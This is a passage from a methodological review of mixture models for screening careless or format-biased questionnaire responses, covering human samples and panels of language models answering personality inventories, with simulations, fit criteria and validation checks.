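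To guard against this, Arias and colleagues advise checking beforehand that one trait dominates the answers. Their check adds a second factor, with the same loading on every unrecoded item, to represent each respondent's tendency to give high or low answers. In their data from 5,928 Dutch respondents to the six-item optimism questionnaire, the trait accounted for 80% of the items' shared variance, the usual minimum for treating a scale as one-dimensional. They also allowed two items with very similar wording to correlate beyond what the trait explained.

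### Fitting two classes from many starting points

The usual algorithm starts from a guess at the parameters. It computes each sheet's class probabilities, re-estimates the parameters from them, and repeats both steps until the log-likelihood stops rising. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the whole data set under the model. With two classes, the log-likelihood often has several peaks, and the algorithm climbs the one nearest its starting point.

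Researchers therefore run the algorithm many times from random starting values and keep the solution with the highest log-likelihood. Uglanova and colleagues used 25 starts. *Heterogeneous profiles of self-directed learning competencies among post-2000s Chinese nursing students* used 200 and carried 50 of them through to a final optimisation. If several starts reach the same highest value, it is probably the true maximum. If only one does, the analyst should add more starts.

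When careless people straightline, or repeat one answer, the variance of the preference for high or low options in the mixture IRT model becomes very large, and an algorithm that starts from a small variance may never reach that value. Uglanova and colleagues recommend fitting the model once with the default starting variance and once with a very large one, such as 1,000, and keeping the solution with the higher log-likelihood. They say 1,000 is arbitrary and expect 500 or 2,000 to work about as well. In their simulation, they used the large value only for data that contained straightliners, but a researcher with real data cannot know in advance whether there are any.

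Their script uses mirt, a free package for the statistics language R. Arias and colleagues provide annotated code for Mplus, a commercial program. *A Constrained Factor Mixture Model for Detecting Careless Responses* also has syntax online.

### Comparing one class with two

A two-class model that includes the one-class model as a special case can never fit worse, so the comparison has to penalise the extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with the formula

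BIC = −2 ln L + k ln N

where ln L is the log-likelihood, k is the number of parameters and N is the number of answer sheets. The analyst prefers the model with the lower BIC.

For ten items with five options each, the one-class model has 50 parameters (ten discriminations and 40 thresholds). The careless class adds six: four thresholds, the variance of the preference and the class share. It would still add six with 100 items, because all items share one set of thresholds in that class. With 500 answer sheets the extra penalty is 6 × ln 500, or 37.3, so the log-likelihood has to rise by more than 18.6 for the two-class model to score better.

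A lower BIC shows that a second class describes the data better. However, *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for finding items that work differently in different groups, points out that a mixture model's fit cannot establish which process produced its classes. The constraints on the careless class rule out many alternatives to carelessness, and the rest have to be checked against external evidence.

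### Entropy, posterior probabilities and the cutoff

If the two-class model wins, the next question is how clearly it separates the sheets. Analysts usually report entropy, which for two classes is

E = 1 − Σᵢ [−pᵢ ln pᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] / (N ln 2)

where pᵢ is the careless probability of sheet i. E is 1 if every sheet belongs to one class with certainty and 0 if every sheet has a probability of .50. Despite the name, higher values are better. Applied studies such as *Assessing the Psychometric Properties of the Child Behaviour Checklist* read values above .80 as clear separation, and the four scales that Arias and colleagues screened in 2020 had values between .78 and .85.

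Entropy is an average over all sheets, so when the careless class is small, it is a poor measure of how well the model identifies that class. Suppose 90 of 100 sheets have a careless probability of .01 and the other ten have one of .60. Entropy is then .83, which passes the usual standard, but four of the ten flagged sheets would be expected to be attentive. The analyst should therefore check the flagged sheets separately by adding up 1 − p across them, where p is each sheet's careless probability. The sum is the expected number of false flags if the model is right.

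The cutoff depends on how much harm each error does. A cutoff of 50% is appropriate if discarding an attentive sheet is as harmful as keeping a careless one. If discarding an attentive sheet does three times as much harm, the cutoff should be 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. In a panel of 56 language models, each wrongly discarded sheet removes a whole model from the study, which favors the higher cutoff. With thousands of persona sheets, a few wrong exclusions hardly matter unless they all affect the same kind of persona.

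### How well the method works on simulated people

With real data, nobody knows which respondents were careless. Two studies avoided this problem by simulating the answers. They report sensitivity, the share of careless respondents that the model flags, and specificity, the share of attentive respondents that it does not flag.

Uglanova and colleagues simulated 500 respondents answering 5, 10 or 20 items, with 200 data sets per condition. Ten per cent of the respondents (50 people) were careless. Depending on the condition, they straightlined, preferred one region of the scale, answered at random, or were split evenly between the last two behaviours. Across conditions, either all items were worded in the same direction or 40% were negatively worded, and the items were either similar or varied in how readily people agreed with them.

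When nobody was careless, the one-class model had the lower BIC in every condition, so the comparison produced no false alarms. When careless respondents were present, the BIC reliably favoured two classes under these conditions:

| Careless answers | 5 items | 10 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightlining | Always | Always | Always |
| Regional preference, alone or with random answers | Mixed wording and varied items | Mixed wording or varied items | Nearly always |
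| Random | Varied items | Always | Always |

In the one exception at 20 items, the items were similar, all worded in the same direction, and strongly discriminating. Attentive people then tend to choose the same option throughout, much like someone with a regional preference.

Detecting that some respondents are careless is easier than estimating how many. On five similar items that all pointed in one direction, the estimated share of careless respondents approached 14%, when the true share was 10%, for every type of carelessness except straightlining. The model underestimated the share of straightliners, putting it at 6% in the worst case, especially when the items all pointed in one direction and discriminated strongly. Longer scales made this underestimate worse, although they made individual straightliners easier to identify.

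Specificity exceeded .90 in every condition, but many flagged respondents could still be attentive, because attentive respondents outnumber careless ones by nine to one. At a specificity of .90, the model would flag 45 of the 450 attentive respondents. Even if it also flagged all 50 careless ones, nearly half of those flagged would be attentive. Sensitivity varied much more than specificity. It rose with longer scales, mixed wording and, for most types of carelessness, more varied items.

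Because researchers rarely know which type of carelessness they face, Uglanova and colleagues recommend scales with at least ten items, worded in both directions and varying in how easy they are to agree with. If all items are worded in the same direction, they recommend at least ten varied items to estimate the share of careless respondents and at least 20 to classify individuals. The six adjectives in the example above are too few, but the 300-item inventory has about 60 items per trait, worded in both directions.

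Researchers generated most of these data from the same equations they then fitted, or from extreme cases of them. The simulation in the 2023 study by Arias and colleagues is a harder test in this respect. Its careless respondents were an equal mixture of five styles: agreeing, disagreeing, choosing the middle, answering at random, and alternating between the two sides of the scale. No single factor produced all five. The attentive answers followed a model of 14 extraversion items estimated from the answers of 203,090 American adults. One version of the scale had seven reverse-keyed items and the other had none.

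The table gives the averages for samples of 500. "Correct flags" is the share of flagged sheets that really were careless.

| Careless share | Sensitivity, balanced scale | Specificity | Correct flags | Sensitivity, positive items only | Specificity | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | .60 | .99 | 70% | .40 | .97 | 27% |
| 10% | .69 | .99 | 85% | .61 | .95 | 57% |
| 20% | .80 | .97 | 89% | .67 | .93 | 70% |
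| 40% | .84 | .96 | 93% | .71 | .67 | 59% |

Samples of 2,000 and 5,000 gave almost the same results on the balanced scale, with sensitivity between .60 and .86 and specificity between .96 and .99 overall. When 10% of respondents are careless, which is a common rate, the model misses about three in ten of them but rarely flags an attentive respondent.

The results were poor without reverse-keyed items. The model relies mainly on the contrast between the two kinds of item, and without it an attentive person with a high trait level looks much like someone who agrees with everything. When Arias and colleagues fitted a two-class model to data with no careless respondents, it flagged 13% of people on the positive-only scale as careless, mostly those with average to high extraversion. The estimated probability of being careless correlated at .51 with the trait. On the balanced scale, the figures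 were 0.4% and .06.

Comparing the two models by BIC first might have prevented many of these false flags, because a researcher who finds no need for a second class flags nobody. But the comparison doesn't help when some respondents really are careless. An analyst who used a risk questionnaire with only forward-keyed items to screen language models could therefore remove the models that most consistently endorsed risk and conclude that the rest were cautious.

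In both simulations, careless respondents were a minority, at most 40%. Neither one shows how the models perform if most answer sheets are biased.

### What 56 answer sheets can support

Meyer and colleagues' panel has one answer sheet from each of 56 models, so a careless class of 10% would hold five or six sheets. The five models that gave the same number for every item are an example of such a class.

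The BIC could still favour two classes. With 56 sheets, the log-likelihood would have to rise by 12.1 for the second class to be worth adding. If the attentive class kept its parameters, each of the five sheets would have to be about 315 times as probable in the careless class as in the attentive one. Under the item parameters from the earlier mixture IRT example, any sheet with the same answer to all ten items of a balanced scale meets this requirement.

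Describing the class is harder than detecting it. Even if the analyst knew which five sheets were careless, the 95% confidence interval for their share in a wider population of models would run from about 4% to 19%. The analyst also has to estimate four thresholds and a variance from the same five sheets. If five straightliners each choose one of five numbers at random, all five numbers appear in fewer than 4% of samples. In the rest, at least one number is missing, and the fitted mixture model estimates that careless respondents never choose it. If that number were 2, a new language model that answered 2 to every item would have no chance of being assigned to the careless class.

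Wurpts and Geiser (2014), in *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?*, discuss such boundary estimates, which are probabilities of exactly zero or one. These estimates have no standard errors and can indicate that the algorithm has stopped at a local maximum of the likelihood instead of the highest one. In their simulations of latent class analysis, samples of 70 were unworkable under virtually every condition, even though the smallest class made up 20% or 33% of the sample. Using more and better items partly compensated for small samples, but not for samples of 70.

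The attentive class is also hard to estimate. On a ten-item scale, its 50 item parameters would have to be estimated from 51 language models, and a 60-item trait scale would have 300 parameters. Jiang, Wang and Weiss (2016), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimation of Item Parameters*, found that 500 respondents were enough in most cases for a model of this kind with several traits and a single class. Published guidelines recommend at least 1,000, although Ikeda (2026), in *A Monte Carlo simulation study of sample size requirements*, notes that such figures often rest on expert consensus. If most language models were biased, the shortage would be worse, because the attentive class has the most parameters and would then have the fewest answer sheets.

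*Profiles of teacher–child interaction quality in groups of 3-year-old children* cites a suggestion by Nylund-Gibson and Choi that 30 cases could be enough if the classes are very distinct. Five answer sheets that repeat one answer for all 300 items are certainly distinct, but an analyst can find them by counting identical answers. A mixture model would be useful for the less obvious cases, which need a large sample.

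The nursing study required each class to contain at least 5% of the sample and at least 20 people. The five constant models meet the 5% minimum but not the minimum of 20. If 10% of models were careless, a panel would need about 200 models to meet both.

With a smaller panel, the analyst has two reasonable options. One is to report each model's trait and bias estimates, which require no other respondents. The other is to estimate the attentive class from a large human sample, such as the 20,993 people who completed the same inventory, and hold that class's parameters fixed while fitting the careless class to the language models. This second option relies on the assumption that the same statements are easy or hard to endorse for people and for language models whose answers follow the items, which is doubtful for items about parties or sleepless nights.

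### What thousands of answer sheets change

Using personas and prompt variants can raise the number of sheets from 56 to several thousand. That gives the careless class enough sheets to estimate its thresholds and makes rare patterns visible. But the BIC assumes that each sheet comes from an independent respondent, which is not true here.

As an extreme example, suppose a second class raises the log-likelihood of 56 sheets by 1, far below the required 12.1. If the analyst copies each sheet 100 times, the gain grows to 100, but the requirement rises only to 25.9 because the penalty depends on the logarithm of N. The two-class model is now preferred, even though the copies add no new information. Sheets from different personas are not exact copies, but those from the same language model share its format bias, so the same thing happens to a lesser degree.

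One remedy is to fit the mixture separately to each language model's answers. With 1,000 personas, the careless share then measures how often the persona did not determine that model's answers, and the analysis does not have to treat the personas as independent language models. This works only if some of the model's completed questionnaires are attentive and others careless.

Another is a multilevel mixture model, which sorts both the sheets within each language model and the language models themselves into classes. *The Impact of Test and Sample Characteristics on Model Selection* examined such models with 50 or 100 groups of 10 or 50 respondents each. A panel of 56 language models with 50 personas each falls within this range, but the panel's ten proprietary models alone would not, however many personas each answered as. The simulation used items with two possible answers and had no careless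 class, so it can help in choosing a study's size but not in judging how accurate the screening would be.

Resampling can show whether the result depends on a few language models. The analyst repeatedly draws language models at random with replacement, keeping all of each one's completed questionnaires together, and refits the mixture model to each draw. If the careless class disappears whenever one family of language models is missing from the draw, the class describes that family's answering habits.

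### A class defined by option position

Every careless class described so far is defined by the answer values chosen, such as a preference for 4s and 5s. A language model that always picks the first option fits such a class only if the options stay in the same order. If the data include both the original and reversed orders, its mix of 1s and 5s looks like an extreme form of random answering. A third class could capture this pattern directly, but it is only a proposal, and the simulations above do not test it.

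Let xᵢ be the answers of respondent i, and let rᵢ be the positions of the chosen options, from first to fifth. In standard order the position of an answer equals its number, and in reversed order it equals 6 minus that number. The likelihood of the data is the product, over all respondents, of

π_A f_A(xᵢ) + π_C f_C(xᵢ) + π_P f_P(rᵢ)

where the three shares π add up to 1. The functions f_A and f_C are the attentive and careless classes of the mixture IRT model. In the position class, each respondent has a favourite position h and chooses it with probability a on every item. The rest of the probability is spread evenly over the other four positions:

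f_P(rᵢ) = Σₕ ωₕ ∏ⱼ q(rᵢⱼ | h), where q = a if rᵢⱼ = h and (1 − a)/4 otherwise

The weight ωₕ is the proportion of sheets in the class whose favourite position is h. The extra class adds six parameters: a, four of the five weights, and the class share. Bayes' rule then gives each sheet three posterior probabilities instead of two.

The general form of the likelihood is standard. *Disentangling individual differences in cognitive response mechanisms for rating scale items* also writes it as a sum over classes, with each class's product over items weighted by that class's share. Earlier models have also included a third class. *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* reports that, in simulations, a three-class model for people who fake personality tests put 97% to 98% of simulated respondents in the correct class.

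The new class needs answers from both option orders in the same row. If a language model answers the questionnaire once in each order, the analyst has to join the two sheets into one row of twelve answers, two for each of the six adjectives, without averaging the pairs. Otherwise a preference for the first position and a preference for "strongly disagree" produce the same row.

The table shows this for shares of 80% attentive, 10% careless and 10% position-driven. The attentive class has the item parameters of the earlier mixture IRT example. The careless class has the same form as the position class, which keeps the comparison simple, but it favours an answer instead of a position. In both of these classes a is .9, and the five favourites are equally common.

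| Respondent | Attentive | Favours an answer | Favours a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first option, standard order only | < .001 | .50 | .50 |
| Always the first option, both orders | < .001 | < .001 | > .999 |
| Always "strongly disagree", both orders | < .001 | > .999 | < .001 |
| Outgoing (5, 4, 5, 1, 2, 1), both orders | > .999 | < .001 | < .001 |
| Mild position bias, both orders | .998 | < .001 | .002 |

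The last row shows the slightly outgoing language model from the previous section. Its answers move by two points whenever the list is reversed, but it almost certainly belongs to the attentive class because it doesn't choose any one position nine times out of ten. The position class includes only language models whose answers depend almost entirely on position. For milder position bias, the position term p from that section is more informative, and the analyst can compute it for a single model.

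A third class also needs more data. *Sample Size Requirements for Applying Mixed Polytomous Item Response Models* (Kutscher, Eid and Crayen, 2019) reports simulations of respondents who differed in how they used the answer scale. With two true classes, the BIC identified the correct number in every data set of 1,000 or more respondents. With three true classes and 15 six-option items, the BIC selected only two classes for one of the two models in 72% of the data sets with 2,500 respondents, but selected the correct three in all of those with 4,500. AIC3, a related criterion that adds 3 per parameter whatever the sample size, was correct in every data set with 2,500.

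Those classes were similar enough to be confused, but crossing the option orders should make a class with a strong position preference easier to tell apart from the others. Before relying on that class, a researcher should simulate language models with known position preferences, using the planned items, orders and number of sheets, and count how many the mixture model classifies correctly.

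## Checking what the flagged answer sheets have in common

A mixture model groups answer sheets that share a statistical pattern, and the researcher then labels a group "careless". Testing whether that label is right needs evidence that wasn't used to fit the model.

### One pattern, several possible causes

A second class can appear for reasons other than carelessness. For example, some respondents may understand the wording differently. A language model that writes long replies but makes no sound could take the words literally and agree that it is both "talkative" and "silent", which the screen would count as a contradiction.

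An extra class may also only compensate for a lopsided distribution, and *Differential Item Functioning* includes a short derivation that shows this for the trait. Suppose two classes answer the items by the same rules and differ only in how the trait θ is distributed, with densities f₁ and f₂ and shares π and 1 − π. The probability of an answer sheet y is then

P(y) = π ∫ P(y | θ) f₁(θ) dθ + (1 − π) ∫ P(y | θ) f₂(θ) dθ = ∫ P(y | θ) [π f₁(θ) + (1 − π) f₂(θ)] dθ

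The right-hand side describes a single class whose trait has an unusual distribution, perhaps lopsided or with two peaks. Data cannot settle which description is correct, because both predict exactly the same answers. Screening models avoid this exact equivalence by giving the careless class its own answering rules. But they usually assume that the trait has a bell-shaped distribution among attentive respondents, so part of the problem remains.

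Answers that do ignore the items can also come from different sources. In *Automated Bot Detection Using Bayesian Latent Class Models in Online Surveys*, Roman, Brandt and Miller (2022) built a mixture model to find bots, their term for both programs and paid workers that fill in surveys indiscriminately. They concluded that no reasonable model could yet separate bots from careless participants without strong and possibly invalid assumptions about how each group answers.

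### The evidence from people

In their 2020 study, Arias and colleagues compared the flagged people with everyone else on two measures that the mixture model had not used. One was the attention item, which told people not to tick any option. In the larger sample, 40% to 53% of the flagged people failed it.

The optimism sample gave weaker support. Only 16% of the flagged people (about seven of 41) failed the item, against 2.2% of the rest (about eight of 364). The researchers had expected more failures because the item came near the end of a long session. Question order may explain some of the flags, because all three optimistic items came before the three pessimistic ones. A person who missed the change of direction could contradict themselves and still notice an unusual instruction.

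The other measure was a set of seven statements chosen because they hardly correlate, such as "I am a homebody" and a statement about the importance of college. Their Cronbach's alpha was between −.10 and .04 among the unflagged people and between .41 and .57 among the flagged ones. The higher values correspond to a small average correlation, about .09 to .16, but attentive answers to these statements should have almost none. The flagged people apparently favoured one side of the scale whatever the statement was. This check cannot confirm random responding, because random answers to unrelated items do not correlate either.

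The flags also overlapped across traits. Of the 78 people flagged on at least one of the three personality scales, 21 were flagged on all three. If the flags had been independent, the average number of people flagged on all three would have been less than one. Another 46 people received only one flag, which could reflect a brief lapse or a mistake by the model.

Uglanova and colleagues looked for similar evidence in the answers of 2,076 people from four online platforms. They had completed five attention checks, including a simple sum, a text box to leave blank and a question about a colour mentioned in the consent form. The correlation between the number of checks passed and the probability of being attentive was only .11 to .20, depending on the scale.

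These correlations are low partly because the checks barely distinguished between people. More than 90% of the sample passed at least four of the five checks. Only 20% passed all five, so at least one check probably flagged many people who were paying attention.

The classes agreed better with each other. The probabilities of being attentive correlated at .51 to .67 between scales, and 8.4% of people fell into the careless class on all five, compared with about 0.03% expected if the classifications were independent. This overlap makes it unlikely that the flags came from a fault in one scale, such as a badly worded item. It does not rule out a stable habit of agreeing with statements, which would also carry over between scales.

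The mixture model's classifications also varied more by platform than the attention checks' did. Uglanova and colleagues used a pseudo-R² to measure how well the platform predicted each classification, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. It was .224 for the mixture model and .071 for the attention checks. They caution that this does not show which measure detects carelessness better. Platforms also attract different people, and differences in reading skill or first language could affect the mixture model's results.

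Roman and colleagues had a more direct criterion, duplicate internet addresses or locations, which they found for 159 of the 395 Mechanical Turk participants in a political survey. The duplicates came from a "click farm", whose workers rushed through surveys in languages foreign to them. The mixture model had no access to the addresses. It described genuine answers with an ordinary factor model and bot answers with a model with no factor. It also predicted class membership from two indices, the more useful of which was how much a person's answers varied within each scale.

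Roman and colleagues report a sensitivity of 71.07% and a specificity of 95.34%, which means the model flagged 113 of the 159 known bots and wrongly flagged 11 of the other 236 people. The paper's discussion treats 95% as the share of bots found, but no whole number out of 159 gives 95.34%, while 225 out of 236 does. In simulations with purely random bots, the same model found at least 96% of them. The click-farm workers were harder to find, probably because their answers were not purely random.

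Taken together, these results support the careless interpretation for many flagged people. They do not support treating each flag as a diagnosis.

### Checks that lose their meaning for language models

A fast answer is not evidence that a language model ignored the item, because response time depends on the server, the length of the reply and how much reasoning the model does.

Attention checks have a different problem, because language models can pass them. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* describes an AI agent, built by Westwood, that gave coherent answers to a survey and passed its attention checks. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) argues that attention checks and consistency tests may both miss language-model respondents, because the models are good at expressing plausible preferences. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), however, found distinctive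 patterns on simple attention checks among answers suspected of coming from language models. Such patterns may help identify who or what answered, but they do not show whether the other answers depend on the items' content.

A model can even pass because of the bias that the researcher wants to detect. If the options are in standard order, with "strongly agree" last, a model that always chooses the last option will pass an instruction to select "strongly agree". Asking for each of the five options once would expose this model, but not one that simply follows instructions. A model restricted to the numbers 1 to 5 will fail the item used by Arias and colleagues, which requires leaving the answer blank.

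Language models also make human data harder to use for comparison. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* tested participants on seven platforms and found that between 6% and 41% failed its AI-detection tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. A researcher who uses a recent online sample to estimate how attentive people answer may therefore be including language models in the human group.

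### Four checks that carry over

Retests, reversed option order, paraphrases and unrelated items all test whether answers depend on content, without assuming anything about human attention. The predictions below follow from the definition of the careless class. The human studies support only the prediction for unrelated items.

| Check | The careless interpretation passes if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
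| Retest | New runs of the flagged sheets receive flags far more often than new runs of the others | The flags move to different sheets |
| Reversed option order | The flagged sheets show no stable trait across the two orders | The same clear trait appears in both orders |
| Paraphrases and opposites | The flagged sheets treat an item's paraphrase and its opposite alike | They agree with the paraphrase and reject the opposite, or the reverse |
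| Unrelated items | The flagged sheets lean in the same direction as before | Their lean disappears |

A retest needs a fresh context and a temperature above zero. Otherwise every sheet would keep its classification, even if it was wrong. The researcher should also count only the new runs, because the original run led to the flag. If the mixture model flags 10% of sheets, a sheet with a 10% chance of being flagged on each run would receive five or more flags in ten new runs only about once in 600 cases. Repeated flags show that the pattern is stable, but a language model that always misunderstands "silent" in the same way would also receive them.

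Reversing the order of the options shows whether the model favors a position or a particular number or wording. Either bias leaves the trait estimate at the midpoint, as expected if the answers are careless. If the estimate is clearly above the midpoint in both orders, the flagged answers still contain some information about the trait, and removing the sheet would discard it.

Agreement between an item and its paraphrase is a poor measure of attention on its own, because a model that always answers 4 agrees with itself perfectly. The check should also include an opposite. If a model answers 4 to "tidy" on a 1-to-5 scale, an attentive sheet should have about 4 for "neat" and 2 for "messy", while a constant one has 4 for both. These words should come from outside the fitted questionnaire, because the flags are already based on contradictions within it.

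The unrelated items need some adaptation. One of the seven that Arias and colleagues used is about having more money to spend next year, which makes little sense for a language model. Statements about matters of taste on which the model has no firm answer are more suitable than plain facts, because format bias can go unnoticed when the answer is firm. The researcher should also examine the unflagged sheets. If the unrelated items correlate there too, the screen has left biased sheets in the data.

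The predictions are different for a sheet answered at random. Its answers should change about as much on a retest as they do when the options are reversed, and it should show no consistent lean on unrelated items. Failing the last check in the table is therefore evidence against carelessness only if the original sheet had a lean.

### Validity scales applied to language models

Clinical psychologists have long used validity scales to detect inconsistent or exaggerated answers before interpreting a questionnaire. Two studies have applied such scales to language models, and both rely on cutoffs rather than mixture models.

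In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) screened reports of confidence instead of personality. Twenty models answered 524 items on subjects such as learning, attention and social reasoning. After most answers, each model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was correct. These choices are useful only if the model keeps its correct answers more often than its wrong ones.

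Cacioli adapted six indices from two clinical inventories. A model counted as invalid if it met any of four conditions:

- It kept at least 95% of its wrong answers.
- It withdrew at least half of its correct answers.
- It withdrew at least half of the answers to items on which at least 85% of models kept theirs.
- It withdrew correct answers more often than wrong ones.

DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B were invalid. To check this result, Cacioli correlated each model's decision to keep an answer with whether the answer was correct. The average correlation was −.20 for these four models and .18 for the other 16.

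The check is not fully independent of the indices, although Cacioli describes the correlation as algebraically separate from them. A model that withdraws correct answers more often than wrong ones must have a negative correlation. Three of the four invalid models did this, so their correlations had to be negative.

The average also combines two kinds of failure. Three of the invalid models had correlations between −.03 and .05, so their choices contained almost no information about correctness. DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of −.80. It withdrew nearly 95% of its correct answers, but reversing its choices would have given a better guide to correctness than any of the 16 valid models provided.

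Cacioli also tested the rules on eight artificial policies with known behaviour. The rules correctly rejected a policy that kept and bet on everything, one that withdrew everything, one that chose at random with equal probability, and two that withdrew correct answers more often than wrong ones. They accepted a policy that kept only correct answers and a less accurate version of it. But they also accepted a policy that kept 80% of its answers at random. Its choices contain no information about correctness, and it passed because it was not extreme enough to reach any cutoff. Cacioli acknowledges that mild biases can pass and suggests using the correlation with correctness to find them.

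Each model took the test only once, but Cacioli did compare two formats: judgements made after answering and choices made beforehand. Twelve of the 20 models had inconsistent validity profiles across the two, so a flag in one format may be weak evidence about the same model in another.

*MindShift* is closer to an ordinary personality study. Its language models answered the 567 true-or-false statements of the Minnesota inventory while playing 100 personas, with each statement in a separate prompt. The researchers excluded one model, Falcon-7B Instruct, because it answered "true" 96% of the time. The inventory's scale for fixed responding detected this without a mixture model, and a simple count would have too.

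The researchers also tested whether the models' answers reflected content by adding sentences to the personas that should raise or lower a particular score, such as a negative view of one's own prospects for the depression scale. In large Qwen and Llama models trained to follow instructions, strong descriptions moved the scores in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time, which could not happen if a model always gave the same answer. But the added sentences came close to restating what the scale measures, so the result shows that these models can follow a clear description. It is weaker evidence about how they answer without one.

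### Planting sheets of known type

Researchers can test a screen on answer sheets whose origin they already know. Ilagan and Falk (2022) developed a version of this test for survey bots in *Supervised Classes, Unsupervised Mixing Proportions*. They started with a sample of people presumed to be genuine and 2,000 simulated sheets with random answers. They computed four indices for every sheet, including Mahalanobis distance, and estimated the average and spread of the indices in each group. For a new sample, they kept those estimates fixed and used a mixture model to estimate only the share of bots.

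This approach can work even when most of the sample is bad. Ilagan and Falk varied the share of bots from 5% to 95%. With 200 genuine people for calibration, the method classified at least 94% of respondents correctly at every share. In their hypothetical example, a fixed cutoff designed to leave 99% of humans unflagged was 97% accurate with 5% bots but only 59% accurate with 95% bots.

The method's weakness is that the planted bots have to resemble the real ones. When the real bots preferred the middle option but the planted ones chose all options equally often, accuracy fell to as low as about 80%. Adding more genuine people to the calibration sample did not fix this, and going beyond 100 people lowered accuracy slightly. Language models are harder to screen this way because nobody has a collection of models known to answer attentively to use as the genuine group. Human answer sheets could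 be used instead if the items make sense for both humans and models.

A planted-sheet test for a questionnaire needs at least four types of sheet. The table describes each type for the six adjectives and gives the share of its sheets that the 2020 model should flag at the 50% cutoff, using the parameters from the earlier worked example.

| Planted type | Standard order | Reversed order | Expected flags in standard order |
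|---|---|---|---|
| First option | All 1s | All 5s | 100% |
| Constant | One randomly chosen answer throughout | The same answer throughout | 80% |
| Random | Every answer equally likely | Every answer equally likely | 9% |
| Content-driven | Drawn from the attentive class | The same answers, apart from noise | Under 1% |

The constant sheets reach only 80% because the model misses rows of 3s. The figure for content-driven sheets assumes continuous answers, as the 2020 model does. For a real study, the researcher would calculate the expected shares from the fitted parameters and the planned items.

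It is best to fit the mixture model to the collected sheets alone, then use the fitted parameters to classify the planted ones. Adding several hundred constant sheets before fitting would shift the careless class toward them, and that class might no longer describe the real data. With two hundred planted sheets of each type, the standard error of each share would be at most 3.5 percentage points.

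The results can reveal simple mistakes, such as forgetting to recode the reverse-keyed items, which would make the model flag many of the content-driven sheets but not the constant ones. They can also show which kinds of carelessness the screen cannot detect in this questionnaire. Cacioli's 80% policy is a reason to include milder carelessness, such as a sheet with answers that follow the content on half of the items and are always the first option on the others.

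Uglanova and colleagues suggest experiments in which some participants must answer without reading the items, but a researcher cannot be sure that they comply. With a language model, the researcher can create planted sheets by deleting the statement and leaving only the instruction and the answer options. The resulting answers cannot depend on the statement's content, and they come from the same model and format as the real data. This reduces the mismatch that lowered the accuracy of Ilagan and Falk's method, although a model may refuse or answer differently when there is no statement.

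The researcher can then run the same four checks on the planted sheets as on the flagged ones. If a flagged model's results resemble those of the first-option sheets on a retest, after reversal and on unrelated items, position bias is the most likely explanation. If they resemble those of the content-driven sheets, the researcher should look for an ambiguous item or a missing trait before excluding the model.

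## Whether language models' answers fall into two classes

The evidence on how well mixture models screen questionnaires comes from real and simulated people. A literature search in December 2026 found no study that fitted a factor mixture or mixture IRT model to questionnaires completed by language models. The closest work does not sort answer sheets into classes. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) applies item response theory to language models' inventories to measure socially desirable answering. Meyer and colleagues separate trait from bias but do not assign any model to a class.

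Whether screening would work on such data therefore depends on the assumptions of models designed for human respondents: most sheets are filled in attentively, careless sheets form a distinct class, the factor model for attentive sheets is correct, and respondents are independent.

### An attentive majority

The mixture equations do not require most sheets to be attentive. The share of sheets in the careless class can take any value between 0 and 1, so a researcher with badly biased data might get an estimate of .80. But the attentive class is more flexible, because its parameters differ from item to item. When most sheets are biased, the software may reach a higher likelihood by fitting the attentive class to the biased majority.

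Suppose 80 of 100 language models lean towards one end of the scale on all six adjectives, but also agree slightly more readily with "bold" than with "timid". Positive discriminations for all six adjectives can capture the lean, and item-specific thresholds can capture the difference between adjectives. The class labelled attentive then describes biased models, and its trait is a preference for high or low answers. The other 20 models, which agree with "talkative" and disagree with "silent", fit this class badly and may be classified as careless. If they are, an analyst who removes the flagged answer sheets will discard the good ones.

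The signs of the discriminations show whether the class labels have been switched. With raw answers, forward- and reverse-keyed items should have opposite signs in the attentive class. The analyst can also fix the signs beforehand, as the 2020 model of Arias and colleagues does through its loadings. This keeps the labels on the right classes, but the software still has to estimate the attentive class from a minority of the sheets, and the simulations of screening accuracy did not cover that situation.

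### One continuum or two kinds of sheet

There may also be no second class to find. Suppose that trait and bias, both measured from the midpoint of the answer scale, are independent and normally distributed across respondents. Everyone then has some of each, and no gap separates biased respondents from unbiased ones. The ratio of two such variables follows a known distribution (the Cauchy distribution), which gives the share of respondents whose bias is larger in size than their trait:

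share = (2/π) × arctan √[s / (1 − s)]

Here s is the proportion of the variance that comes from bias. If s is 85%, which is typical of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested, bias exceeds trait in about 75% of models. If s is 12%, which is typical of people, the figure is about 22%. The table applies the formula to the range of s across the five personality traits.

| Respondents | Variance due to bias | Respondents with more bias than trait |
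|---|---|---|
| People | 9–16% | 19–26% |
| All 56 models | 81–90% | 71–80% |
| 51 models, without the constant ones | 78–87% | 69–77% |

In the six-adjective example with equal class shares, the 2020 model flags every sheet whose bias exceeds its trait. Applied to this continuum, it would discard about 42 of the 56 language models, even though models just on either side of that cutoff hardly differ. For example, it would discard a model with a trait of 0.50 and a bias of 0.51 but keep one with a trait of 0.51 and a bias of 0.50. Removing the five constant models first barely changes the result.

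In human data, mixture studies have traced most contradictory answers to between 4% and 20% of respondents. A continuum without any careless group could produce flag rates at the upper end of that range, so a flag rate alone cannot show that such a group exists among people. The evidence for one comes from other sources, such as the attention items. The formula also overstates the human share on scales where the average person is far from the midpoint, such as conscientiousness.

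Mixture software readily splits a continuous trait into groups. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) uses several overlapping normal distributions to approximate the uneven distribution of a continuous trait. For one of the five traits in its personality data, this produced three clusters of respondents, with average answers of 4.02, 3.41 and 3.07. The clusters reflect real differences in how people answered, but they are the high, middle and low ranges of a single trait.

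#### Where real clusters could come from

Five of the 56 language models each gave 300 identical answers, which a continuous statistical model with an ordinary amount of noise would practically never produce. The panel may therefore contain a small distinct class alongside a continuum of the other 51.

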